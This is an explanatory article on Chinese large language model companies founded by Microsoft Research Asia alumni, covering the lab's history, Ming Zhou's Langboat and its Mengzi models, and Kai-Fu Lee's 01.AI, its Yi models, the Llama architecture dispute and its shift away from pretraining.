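# Chinese large language model companies founded by Microsoft Research Asia alumni

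## What is Microsoft Research Asia, and which model companies did its alumni found?

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) is Microsoft's basic research laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft opened it in 1998 as Microsoft Research China, and many of its former staff became professors, executives and founders in China's technology industry. Three of them started companies that build or sell large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Ming Zhou, who spent most of his career at the lab, founded Langboat in 2021. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran the lab for its first two years, founded 01.AI in 2023. Daxin Jiang, who did research there for four years and then worked much longer in Microsoft's product engineering, founded StepFun the same year.

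### The laboratory

Microsoft (1998) announced the lab on 5 November 1998 as its second research site outside the United States. Work was to begin the following January, which is why some of the early staff date the lab to 1999. Lee, a speech recognition specialist who had joined Microsoft in July 1998, was its managing director. The lab's first goals were to make computers easier to use through speech, handwriting, gesture and face recognition, and above all to make it easier to enter Chinese, with its thousands of characters.

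Microsoft also had commercial reasons. Customers in mainland China bought more than 1.5 million PCs in the first half of 1998, and forecasters expected sales of 8.3 million in 2000. But the main attraction was the more than 3,500 doctoral students and PhD-level computer scientists at Tsinghua University, Peking University and the computing institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Lee planned to recruit from and run joint projects with them.

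Microsoft's corporate budget funded the lab entirely. Eric Chang, a senior director there, argued that this was the lab's great advantage in a feature Microsoft published on its website for the lab's twentieth anniversary. He estimated that researchers at other companies spent 30 to 80 percent of their time lobbying for funds, and that professors spent half of theirs on grant proposals. In 2004 *MIT Technology Review* called the lab "the world's hottest computer lab". In 2018 the lab's language researchers helped build a system that Microsoft judged as accurate as a bilingual person at translating Chinese news sentences into English.

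Much of the lab's influence on China came through students. In its first ten years it grew from a dozen employees to 350, plus as many interns, according to Microsoft (2008). Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia* gives a total of 2,500 student interns for that decade. Zhou's language group alone trained 500 interns from more than 30 universities over about twenty years, according to *Ming Zhou*, Langboat's biography of its founder. Zhou was also a supervisor at five Chinese universities and supervised 20 doctoral students to completion. This let students earn a degree from a Chinese university while learning research from a Microsoft employee. Zhou also directed joint laboratories with Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

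Microsoft also funded computer science training in Chinese universities. In June 2002 it signed the Great Wall Plan, an agreement with China's Ministry of Education, and committed 200 million RMB over three years. Microsoft still runs academic programmes from the lab, including one for visiting scholars. The lab's former staff and interns have had an alumni association since November 2016.

The lab also produced engineering groups, which are relevant to Jiang's career. One was the Microsoft Search Technology Center, which worked on the Bing search engine and later became the Software Technology Center Asia (STCA). People outside Microsoft often treat MSRA and STCA as one institution, but the company still keeps them separate. MSRA does research, while STCA builds products such as Windows, Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

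### Large language models in brief

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The network uses the text so far to produce a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

The network's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and large models have billions. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They try to minimise the average of −log p(next token | all tokens before it) over the training text. This takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the model's size and the amount of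 text makes training cost about four times as much. Because of this expense, several Chinese startups have had to choose between training their own large models and using somebody else's.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers or one bank's documents. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so a company can do it without owning a large computing cluster. The company can start from an open-weight model, which is a pretrained model whose parameters anyone can download and run.

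Using a mixture of experts also saves money. The designer splits parts of the network into many blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, for example, has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active. It needs about as much computation as a small model, but the machine must still hold all 196 billion parameters in memory.

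### Lee, Zhou and Jiang at Microsoft

The table sets out who was where, including the other people who lead or advise StepFun.

| Person | Role in a model company | At MSRA | Elsewhere in Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | Founder, 01.AI | Director, 1998–2000 | Vice-president in the US, 2000–2005 |
| Ming Zhou | Founder, Langboat | 1999–2020, finally as assistant managing director | None |
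| Daxin Jiang | Co-founder and chief executive, StepFun | Researcher, 2007–2011 | STCA, 2011–2023 |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder and technology chief, StepFun | None | Microsoft Research in Redmond |
| Jiao Binxing | Co-founder, StepFun | Co-author with MSRA staff; no post confirmed | Former employee; post unclear |
| Zhang Xiangyu | Chief scientist, StepFun | Intern | None |
| Harry Shum | Adviser, StepFun | Former head of the lab | Executive vice-president |

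Lee's connection to MSRA is the most famous and the oldest. In 2000 Lee returned to the United States to run Microsoft's interactive services division, and in July 2005 left for Google. Microsoft sued over a non-compete agreement, and the companies settled that December. After four years as president of Google China, Lee set up the venture capital firm Innovation Works (now Sinovation Ventures) in 2009. Lee founded 01.AI in March 2023, about 23 years after last directing the lab. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was introduced in 2017, so Lee can hardly have learned the technique behind 01.AI's Yi models at MSRA. Lee could, however, have gained a reputation and many contacts among Chinese computer scientists there.

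When Zhou left the lab at the end of 2020, by contrast, he was already working on the kind of technology his company would sell. He had built one of China's first Chinese–English translation systems for a doctorate at Harbin in 1991, then taught at Tsinghua and led work on a Chinese–Japanese translation product for a company in Japan. He joined the lab in 1999 and stayed for 21 years. In that time his group moved from statistical translation to neural networks, supplied research for Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, and in 2019 produced UniLM, a pretrained language model.

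Lee and Zhou overlapped at the lab in 1999 and 2000, and two decades later Zhou joined Lee's firm, Sinovation Ventures. The firm's *Ming Zhou* lists his post there as chief scientist of its AI institute. He began incubating a language model company with Sinovation's backing, and Langboat was formally established in June 2021. Lenovo's venture arm and others invested later. Lee therefore founded one of the three companies and was an early backer of another.

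Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business* gives the fullest account of Jiang's career. He completed a doctorate at Buffalo in 2005 and was briefly an assistant professor in Singapore before joining MSRA in March 2007. He worked there for four years on data mining and on search that adapts to the user and the context. In 2011 he moved to STCA, where he rose to deputy head and chief scientist. In March 2023 he became a Microsoft vice-president, in charge of more than 400 scientists and engineers who built algorithms and infrastructure for Bing and supplied language models to products such as Office and Xbox. StepFun was founded on 6 April 2023, weeks after that promotion.

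Many articles nonetheless call Jiang the former chief scientist of MSRA. Chen's *Shanghai AI start-up founded by ex-Microsoft engineers bets on ‘scaling law’* does, as does the same Pandaily article that places the title at STCA. Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026) has the same contradiction. The closest source to a first-hand record is a professional biography from Jiang's Microsoft years, preserved in a course catalogue as Coursalytics' *Daxin Jiang*. It lists him as chief scientist of STCA at the time, and as "Lead Researcher" at MSRA from 2007 to 2011. The Wire China's *China's AI Industry* also places the title at STCA. The title therefore belongs to STCA, and Jiang spent the twelve years between leaving the research lab and founding StepFun building a search engine and its language tools.

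### The rest of StepFun's leadership

StepFun has more former Microsoft people among its known leaders than the other two companies, but few of them were on MSRA's staff. Zhu Yibo, the chief technology officer, held a Microsoft Research doctoral fellowship in 2015 and then worked for Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington. Tech Buzz China's *ZHU Yibo (朱亦博)* (2026) credits Zhu with early work there on RoCE, which lets computers in a data centre read one another's memory directly over Ethernet. Experience with RoCE is valuable for training one model on thousands of chips. Zhu later built computing clusters of more than 10,000 graphics processors at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and then worked for Google Cloud. Of these employers, ByteDance is the most likely to have prepared Zhu for StepFun.

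There is less evidence that Jiao Binxing, the third co-founder, was a member of MSRA. The dblp page *Daxin Jiang* lists a paper on speech recognition that Jiao wrote with Jiang and Furu Wei, now MSRA's chief scientist. Engineers at STCA often worked with the lab next door, so the joint paper does not show that Jiao was a member.

Zhang Xiangyu, the chief scientist, came to StepFun from the computer vision company Megvii. Zhang co-wrote the 2015 ResNet paper with three others. In ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the block has to learn only a correction. This made it possible to train networks of more than a hundred layers, and language models use the same method today. The work came out of MSRA, where Zhang was an intern, although LabIndex's *StepFun* places it at Megvii. Zhang certainly learned something from the lab while helping to write one of the most influential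 papers in the field, but an internship is a different connection from a staff job.

When Jiang left Microsoft, Pandaily reported that two former MSRA colleagues were backing his venture: a standard-bearer for Microsoft's Chinese employees and the young chief executive of a well-known AI company. The descriptions fit Harry Shum, who once headed MSRA and later ran all of Microsoft's AI research, and Yin Qi, the founder of Megvii. LabIndex lists Shum as an adviser to StepFun. Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes* reports that Yin became StepFun's chairman on 26 January 2026, responsible for strategy and technical direction.

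### Is MSRA the training ground of China's AI leaders?

Admirers call the lab the "Whampoa Military Academy" of Chinese AI, after the school in Guangzhou that trained officers for both sides of China's civil war. In *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, 赵 relayed a June 2023 Financial Times warning that moving researchers abroad would gut "an essential training ground" for Chinese talent.

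The claim is too strong for the founders of the leading model startups. Investors and the press gave the name "six AI tigers" to Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. Only 01.AI and StepFun have founders from Microsoft. Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. MiniMax's Yan Junjie had been an executive at the computer vision company SenseTime, and Baichuan's Wang Xiaochuan had founded the search engine Sogou. DeepSeek, which is not one of the six but became better known than any of them, began inside Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Zhipu, Moonshot and Baichuan all have founders who studied at Tsinghua, so by this count Tsinghua has a better claim than Microsoft. The credit is hard to divide, though, because Lee set out from the start to recruit at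 Tsinghua.

The claim holds up better for senior leaders than for founders. A Reuters investigation of August 2026, published in Hong Kong by The Standard as *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, found MSRA alumni among the senior leaders of both SenseTime and DeepSeek. So a company can benefit from the lab without having a founder from it, and MiniMax may have benefited indirectly, through SenseTime. It is hard to say how much without counting where the people who build China's leading models studied and worked. Microsoft's figures of hundreds of staff and thousands of interns cover everyone who passed through the lab, in graphics and networking as well as language, and don't show what share of any model company's workforce they make up.

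The lab's alumni also do not seem to have founded a second wave of model developers since 2022. The clearest smaller case is SiliconFlow, which former MSRA researcher Yuan Jinhui started in August 2023. It mostly runs other developers' models and charges customers by the token, so it is more a supplier to the industry than a rival of StepFun. A Chinese token supplier incorporated on 29 August 2023, very probably SiliconFlow, applied in 2026 to list in Hong Kong. The applicant had revenue of 55.3 million RMB in 2025 and lost 345.5 million RMB.

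### The lab since 2023

MSRA became a political problem for Microsoft at about the time Lee and Jiang were starting their companies. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the lab was seeking visas to move some of its best AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, a plan that might affect 20 to 40 people. TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) reports that Microsoft described the plan as opening a new lab under MSRA, with staff from its labs around the world.

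Four current and former employees cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft Debates What to Do With AI Lab in China* said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, had debated the lab's future for at least a year. According to Fudzilla's summary of the same reporting, American officials had asked whether Microsoft could sensibly keep a 200-person advanced technology lab in China, and Microsoft answered that it had limited what researchers there could work on. Smith told US lawmakers in 2023 that the company did no quantum computing research in China. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, denied that there had been any "talk or push to close" the lab. But two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing it and chose to move some of its best people instead.

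Moving them proved difficult. In May 2024, GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?* put the number of cloud and AI staff offered jobs abroad at 700 to 800. Reuters later reported that 1,000 top engineers had received offers and only about a third had accepted. Microsoft has confirmed the offers but not the numbers, which cover its engineers in China generally, not just the lab. Many senior people who declined left anyway for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do research at the same level and stay near their families. The relocation offers, meant to keep expertise away from Chinese competitors, therefore sent it to them in some cases. US export controls, which restrict the chips and models that Microsoft's engineers in China can use, gave people another reason to leave.

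The lab remains open. Chen's *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai* makes clear that the AI lab Microsoft was reported to have shut in 2025 was a different facility, the IoT & AI Insider Lab, which dated from 2019. MSRA has also spread out, with staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to its *About us* page. The Singapore lab completed its first year in September 2026. Microsoft told Reuters that it remains committed to the Chinese market, although it said in 2024 that China brought in just 1.5 percent of its revenue. Two of Reuters' sources said access to Chinese engineers was one of its reasons for staying.

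## What did Ming Zhou build at Langboat?

Langboat makes small Chinese language models and sells software that uses them to companies, for tasks such as translating documents, tracking financial news and searching internal files. Zhou chose from the start not to compete on model size. His researchers' small models did well on benchmarks in 2021, but as of July 2026 the company had not published a new base model (a pretrained model before fine-tuning) for two years. Its newest product is a system for running AI agents inside companies.

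### UniLM, the model Zhou's group made at Microsoft

In 2019 there were two main designs for pretrained language models. Google's BERT learned to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. It was good at classifying a text or finding an answer in one, but it was hard to use for writing, because the words to the right do not exist yet. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict each word from the words to its left, so it could write but could not use later words to interpret earlier ones. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Dong, Yang et al., 2019) presented UniLM, a single network trained both to interpret text using the words on both sides and to write.

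They did this by changing the network's attention step. For each token, the network computes a score for every token in the text, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from the other tokens according to those weights. UniLM first adds a mask, M, to the scores:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q and K contain the vectors that produce the scores, d is the length of those vectors, and V contains the information to blend. An entry of M is 0 where one token may use another, and −∞ where it may not. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, and e to the power of −∞ is zero, so a blocked token gets no weight. The network's parameters stay the same whichever mask the developers choose.

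| Mask | What the network can use to predict a word | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional, as in BERT | The words on both sides | Classifying texts, finding answers |
| Left-to-right, as in GPT | The words before it | Writing long texts |
| Sequence-to-sequence | All of a source text, plus the earlier words of the output | Summarising, answering in new words |

The researchers hid 15 percent of the tokens and trained the network to recover them. They used the bidirectional mask a third of the time, the sequence-to-sequence mask another third, and one-directional masks the rest, split evenly between left-to-right and right-to-left. They started from the larger version of BERT, which has about 340 million parameters, and trained it further on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. At the speed they reported, this took about three weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

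UniLM did about as well as BERT on GLUE, a set of nine language understanding tasks, and slightly better at finding answers in a passage (83.4 against 81.8 on the SQuAD 2.0 test). Its largest gain came on a test where models had to write their answers instead of copying them from the passage. UniLM scored 82.5, against 45.4 for the best earlier system that wrote its answers. The researchers also had UniLM write nine million practice questions, and further training on these raised its SQuAD score to 87.6. Bao, Dong and colleagues, again including Zhou, later trained a network on both gap-filling and writing with the same input text (*UniLMv2*, 2020).

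Langboat's *Dr. Ming Zhou* credits Zhou with leading UniLM, which won a Chinese internet technology award in 2019. He ran the group that made it, but he is eighth of the paper's nine authors, and four others share the main credit. One of the four, Furu Wei, is still at the lab. The group, since renamed, carried on without Zhou, and its page, Microsoft Research's *General Artificial Intelligence*, lists many later models for text, speech, images and scanned documents. Microsoft had published UniLM's code and parameters, so any company could build on them. Zhou therefore left with experience and a reputation, but no technology that competitors lacked.

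### The first Mengzi models

Langboat named its models Mengzi, after the philosopher Mencius. *Mengzi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2021) described the first of them and listed Zhou as the last author. The first four authors were interns from Chinese universities, so Zhou evidently continued the lab's habit of doing research with students. The paper opens with Mencius's saying that force does not win people's hearts, and the English version adds, "Genuine power only comes from practicality."

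Langboat argued that pretrained models were too expensive for many practical uses, and that the usual ways of shrinking them had drawbacks. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, but the large one has to be trained first. Compression can change a network's structure so much that standard software can't run it. Langboat instead kept a standard small design, RoBERTa (Facebook's improved version of BERT), and tried to improve its performance through better training. Customers could then upgrade by swapping in new parameters.

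The main model, Mengzi-BERT-base, has 103 million parameters. Langboat made a finance version of the same size by training it further on 20 gigabytes of financial news, company announcements and research reports. It also released a version for captioning images and a 220-million-parameter model for writing text, Mengzi-T5-base.

The general training data was 300 gigabytes of Chinese text from Wikipedia, news and the web. Langboat used 32 Nvidia 3090-series graphics cards, a type sold for gaming PCs. Attention compares every token in a passage with every other, so short passages take much less computation. The researchers therefore used 128-token passages for the first 90% of training and 512-token passages for the last 10%.

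Besides filling gaps, the network had to label each word's part of speech, pick out names, and judge whether two sentences were in the right order. These extra tasks were meant to teach the network more grammar from the same text. They were used only in training, so they added no computation when the model was used. The researchers also corrected the training signal for the damage that gaps do to a sentence, but left the explanation of how for later.

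Zhang and colleagues claim that the 103-million-parameter model beat RoBERTa on all nine tasks in CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, but by their own figures it was slightly worse at classifying app descriptions (60.68 against 60.80). The average gain was 3.7 points, and more than half of it came from a single test of what pronouns refer to, where the score rose from 67.2 to 87.5. The finance version gained little from its extra training, beating the general Mengzi model by 0.02 to 1.1 points on four kinds of financial task.

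A larger Mengzi, with about a billion parameters, reached the top of the public CLUE ranking in July 2021 and stayed there for more than three months. It beat the 200-billion-parameter PanGu on seven of the nine tasks. The researchers had prepared for each task separately. For a test of Chinese idioms, they collected extra example sentences for every idiom in the test's dictionary. Competitors tuned their models for the ranking too, so this did not make the comparison unfair. But the tasks were narrow and known to the developers in advance, and CLUE does not test open-ended writing. Langboat's samples of Mengzi-T5-base's writing are much weaker. In an advertisement for a laptop bag, the narrator often travels for work in one sentence and is a student a few sentences later.

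### From MengziGPT to Mengzi3

Langboat tried several ways to make small models more flexible. According to its *Open-Sourced Models*, it trained Mengzi-T5-base-MT on 27 datasets with 301 prompts so that users could describe a task in words. ReGPT, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, apparently looked up text in a database instead of storing everything in its parameters.

By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Langboat was offering a conversational model called MChat. AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported that MChat came in versions as small as one billion parameters, compared with about 170 billion for GPT, which made it cheaper to run. Langboat would also supply a 100-billion-parameter version on request. Its next chatbot was MengziGPT. Companies in China must register such a model before offering it to the public, and the registration code on Langboat's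 website is dated 5 December 2023.

In late March 2024 the company released Mengzi3-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that businesses can use free of charge. According to Langboat's *Mengzi3-13B-Base*, the model uses the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and Langboat made it by "continuing to train" on trillions of tokens. That wording suggests that Langboat started from an existing model, which it does not name. The company's website calls its Mengzi models "fully self-developed", which is at least an overstatement, since the design is Meta's. Like Llama, GPT and nearly all large models since GPT, Mengzi3 predicts text from left to right, so it does not use the flexible masks that made UniLM distinctive.

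Langboat compared the 13B model with nine others, most of them Chinese and of similar size or smaller. The model came first on two tests of general knowledge and one of Chinese reasoning, third in mathematics and fourth in programming.

A smaller model, Mengzi3-8B, followed within about two months. It needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a MacBook or a good gaming PC. Langboat's *Mengzi3-8B-Base* reports that the model beat Meta's Llama3-8B on all five tests and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B on four. Yi scored far higher on the fifth, a programming test (61.1 against 43.2).

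The 8B model also scores higher than Langboat's own 13B model on the general knowledge test MMLU, 73.7 against 65.1, but Langboat probably tested the two differently. The 7B version of a competitor, Baichuan2, scores higher in the 8B model's table than the 13B version does in the 13B model's table. All of these comparisons are Langboat's own, and they are more than two years old.

Langboat has not published a newer base model since. On 27 July 2026, the most recent of its 21 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was a chat version of Mengzi3-8B, last updated in September 2024. That chat model had about 8,000 downloads a month, while the 13B base model had only 12 downloads. Langboat may have trained newer models privately for its products.

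### Funding, customers and products

Lee's Sinovation Ventures led Langboat's first two funding rounds, the seed round through its AI institute and the angel round through its Frontier Technology Fund. In 2022, about a year after Langboat was founded, Lenovo Capital and the Fidelity-backed venture firm Eight Roads led a "Pre-A" round of nearly 100 million RMB (about $15 million), according to Sinovation Ventures' *Sinovation Incubated NLP Startup Langboat Completed Pre-A Financing*.

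Beijing Zhongguancun Science City, which the government of Beijing's Haidian district funds, led the next round in March 2023. China Daily's *LangBoat completes Pre-A financing round* (2023) puts the company's total funding after that round at several hundred million RMB. On 20 March, days after the announcement, Langboat's first backer, Lee, said that he would start another AI company. It became 01.AI, a competitor to Langboat with much larger ambitions.

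No revenue figure, valuation, plan to list shares or later funding round appears to be public. In May 2026, Langboat's website still listed only investors from 2023 and earlier.

The business has changed less than the models. In May 2026 Langboat named seven main partners and customers:

- Huawei Cloud and Transn, a translation company, use its machine translation.
- CICC, an investment bank, uses it for financial documents. Langboat says this made the bank's translators 40 percent more efficient.
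- China AMC, a fund manager, uses it to detect bad news about companies.
- Hithink RoyalFlush, a financial information company, uses it to extract information from text and work out what users want.
- DataStory uses it to write marketing copy.
- COL, an online literature company, uses it to help authors write novels.

Sinovation had already named four of the seven as partners in 2022: Huawei Cloud, Transn, RoyalFlush and DataStory. Langboat's best-known customers therefore seem to come mostly from its first two years. By March 2023 the company was also selling an assistant for writing online novels.

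As of May 2026, Langboat sold four products: a knowledge base that answers questions from a company's documents, a meeting assistant, a tool for building agents, and LangClaw. LangClaw runs "digital workers", AI agents that carry out tasks across a company's software. The main example in Langboat's *LangClaw Enterprise Digital Workforce Platform* is a weekly business report. LangClaw collects figures from the customer database, other business systems and spreadsheets, looks for trends and anomalies, makes charts, and sends the result by email or workplace chat. Langboat says this cuts the work from three hours to ten minutes, but does not name a customer or describe a test. The agents run in an isolated environment, and LangClaw logs their actions so that the company using it can check them.

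### Did usefulness matter more than size?

Zhou argued that a business needs a model that does its particular job cheaply, and that a small model can often do this. The jobs he listed in 2022 included search, translation, business forecasting and writing reports. Langboat's early record supports him. Within two years of its founding, it was working with well-known companies in finance, translation and publishing, on perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars. It was still launching products in 2026.

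Langboat later built much larger models. The main Mengzi model of 2021 had 103 million parameters, and the largest open one of 2024 had about 130 times as many. The first Mengzi models needed separate fine-tuning for each task. After seeing ChatGPT, customers could expect one model to handle many tasks, which required a larger network.

Small models also stopped being distinctive as Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI all published good ones, which appear in Langboat's own comparison tables. A bank could download and adapt one of those instead of using Langboat's. This helps explain why the company now puts more effort into the software around the model. Customers can choose which models their LangClaw agents use, so the product may not depend on Mengzi at all.

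Langboat says The Information, a technology publication, named it in 2023 as one of five companies that could become China's OpenAI. Langboat was not on the later list of six AI tigers. Zhou was probably right that many business tasks do not need the largest model, but that favored his competitors' small models as much as his own. Without revenue figures, it is hard to tell whether working closely with customers has made up for this lack of advantage.

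## Why did Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stop training its own large models?

01.AI stopped training large models because Lee decided it had too little chance of coming first in a race whose cost kept rising. The company had published one of the best open-weight models of 2023, and in October 2024 it placed sixth in a public chatbot ranking. In January 2025, most of the people who trained its models moved to Alibaba, its main outside investor. 01.AI now adapts other developers' models for companies and governments, and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027.

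### A billion-dollar valuation in eight months

Lee began hiring in March 2023, and 01.AI started operating in June. By early November, when it released its first model, Alibaba's cloud division had led a funding round that valued the company at more than $1 billion, as The Decoder reported. TMTPost (2024) puts the round at $250 million, far more than Langboat had raised since 2021. The other main investor was Lee's Sinovation Ventures.

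01.AI stopped training its own large models because it needed the money. *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says* (Liao, 2023) reports that training had already put the company tens of millions of dollars in debt. Lee also said that the company had overdrawn its bank account to buy chips because of US limits on Nvidia's exports to China.

### How 01.AI made Yi-34B

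01.AI's first model, Yi-34B, has 34 billion parameters. *Yi* (2024), the company's technical report, explains that the engineers chose this size so the model would fit on a gaming graphics card. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model needs 68 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to 17 gigabytes, which fits in the 24 gigabytes of an Nvidia RTX 4090. The rounded chat model lost about one point on the general knowledge test MMLU.

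01.AI's engineers then trained the model for longer than usual, on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. The standard rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation recommends about one trillion tokens for a model of this size. Training took roughly 6 × 34 billion × 3.1 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²³, operations. The extra data tripled the cost of training, but it gave users a better model that was no more expensive to run.

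Most of the work went into choosing the text. The engineers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed material in several passes:

- Simple rules threw out pages with blocked words, garbled characters or a lot of repetition.
- One trained filter measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p(next token). It is high when a simple language model predicts a text badly.
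- Other filters scored pages for their resemblance to Wikipedia, their coherence and their toxicity, in which 01.AI included violence, pornography and political propaganda.
- The engineers then grouped similar pages, dropped the poor groups and deleted duplicates.

Chinese web pages needed the trained filters most, because a larger share of them were pornography or gambling sites that simple rules missed.

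01.AI used fewer than 10,000 conversations for fine-tuning, and its engineers checked every one. Other developers were using hundreds of thousands or millions. Fine-tuning ran for 300 steps of 64 conversations each, so it covered the set only about twice.

| Test | Yi-34B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 83.7 | 53.3 | 55.5 | 71.0 |
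| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 66.1 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 38.4 | 54.8 | 65.3 |

Yi-34B beat a Meta model twice its size on three of these four tests, and beat GPT-4 in Chinese. It was weak at programming, partly because 01.AI had deliberately left most code and mathematics out of the pretraining text. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote, the chat version scored 1110 in December 2023, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1117 but well below GPT-4 Turbo's 1243. The 133-point gap with GPT-4 Turbo means voters prefer the stronger model about 68 percent of the time.

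Epoch AI's *Yi-34B* ranks the model fifth of the 33 that the research group was tracking at the model's release, and 206th of 253 more recently.

### The dispute over Llama

Soon after Yi's release, a Hugging Face user, ehartford, pointed out that it had exactly the same architecture as Meta's Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (blocks of numbers). An architecture is the plan of a network's layers and does not include its parameters. The user asked 01.AI to restore the original names because tools written for Llama would not work on Yi without them.

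Chinese media treated it as a scandal. 01.AI first replied that it had built on the proven structure of GPT and on the industry's best public results, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s AI large language model Yi used Meta’s Llama architecture* (2023). Richard Lin, who ran the company's open-source work, then apologised on Hugging Face, saying the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company told the South China Morning Post that it had not meant to hide the model's source.

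Some users argued that 01.AI had also broken Meta's licence, which barred developers from using Llama's code to improve other language models. A developer who had worked on Hugging Face's version of the code replied that that version was not under Meta's licence.

The dispute came back in February 2024, when The New York Times reported that 01.AI had built its system on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that Meta had not invented the features that set Llama apart from the original transformer. Two came from Google and one from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology. Researchers at MSRA helped develop another, a reordering of the steps in each layer that makes training more reliable. EleutherAI argued that language models differ mainly in their training data, and that Meta had published almost nothing about its own data.

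EleutherAI is right about the technology. 01.AI trained Yi's parameters from scratch, so it borrowed less than Langboat probably did for Mengzi3. But 01.AI's first reply was evasive, because the company credited GPT and left out Llama. The March 2024 technical report states that Yi's code is based on Llama's.

### Yi-Lightning and the price war

01.AI's next flagship, Yi-Large, was a much bigger model, and the company kept its parameters private. When 01.AI launched Yi-Large in 2024, Lee was already planning a successor called Yi-XLarge, according to Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*.

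In May 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model for one yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens. Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97 percent, and Baidu and Tencent followed, according to a Reuters report carried by DW (2025). Startups that charged for access to their models now had to match the prices of companies with far more money.

Yi-Lightning, which came out that October, was cheaper to run. It is a mixture of experts, and such a model wastes chips if its router sends most tokens to a few experts while the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

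penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. N × Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 when the tokens are spread evenly, and N when one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability. 01.AI's engineers found that pushing every expert towards an equal share was too strict, so they mainly balanced the load between small groups of experts and made the penalty on individual experts a thousand times weaker.

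They also saved memory. To write each new token, a model uses stored vectors (the K and V of the attention formula) for all the earlier tokens. In three of every four layers, Yi-Lightning keeps these vectors only for recent tokens. The remaining layers share theirs in pairs, which halves the memory they need. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) gives a saving of up to 82.8 percent. That matches the saving for a text of 65,536 tokens if the three layers keep vectors for only the last 4,096, or 1/16 of the text, since ¾ × 1/16 + ¼ × ½ leaves 17.2 percent of the original memory.

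On 16 October 2024 Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place, tied with a version of xAI's Grok-2. It ranked between second and fourth in Chinese, mathematics, programming and difficult questions. 01.AI acknowledged that the model did worse on standard academic tests, and suggested those tests were a poor guide to usefulness. But the company had also trained the model heavily on human preferences, which is what the Arena measures, and called this training key to the result. It had also replaced its small fine-tuning set with 1.6 million examples, many written by other models.

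### The move to Alibaba

On 2 January 2025, less than three months later, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced a joint laboratory for industrial models. According to a harsher account from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, relayed in TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025), 01.AI had laid off its entire pretraining and infrastructure teams in mid-December, including staff in Silicon Valley, and Alibaba had offered them jobs by the end of the month. Sources told Yicai that the two companies had agreed on a price for a pretraining team of about 60 people.

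Lee called the reports of a sale completely false. In *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, an interview KrASIA published in English, he said that Alibaba led the new laboratory and that some of his staff had joined it. He would not say whether they had been free to stay. Alibaba gained most of the people who had trained Yi, whether or not it paid for the team.

Lee also said in an interview carried by LongPort that 01.AI would continue some pretraining but would "no longer chase super large models". Alibaba would train the large models, and 01.AI would use them to improve its own smaller ones. This plan does not seem to have lasted, as the company closed the public service that gave developers access to its models in September 2026.

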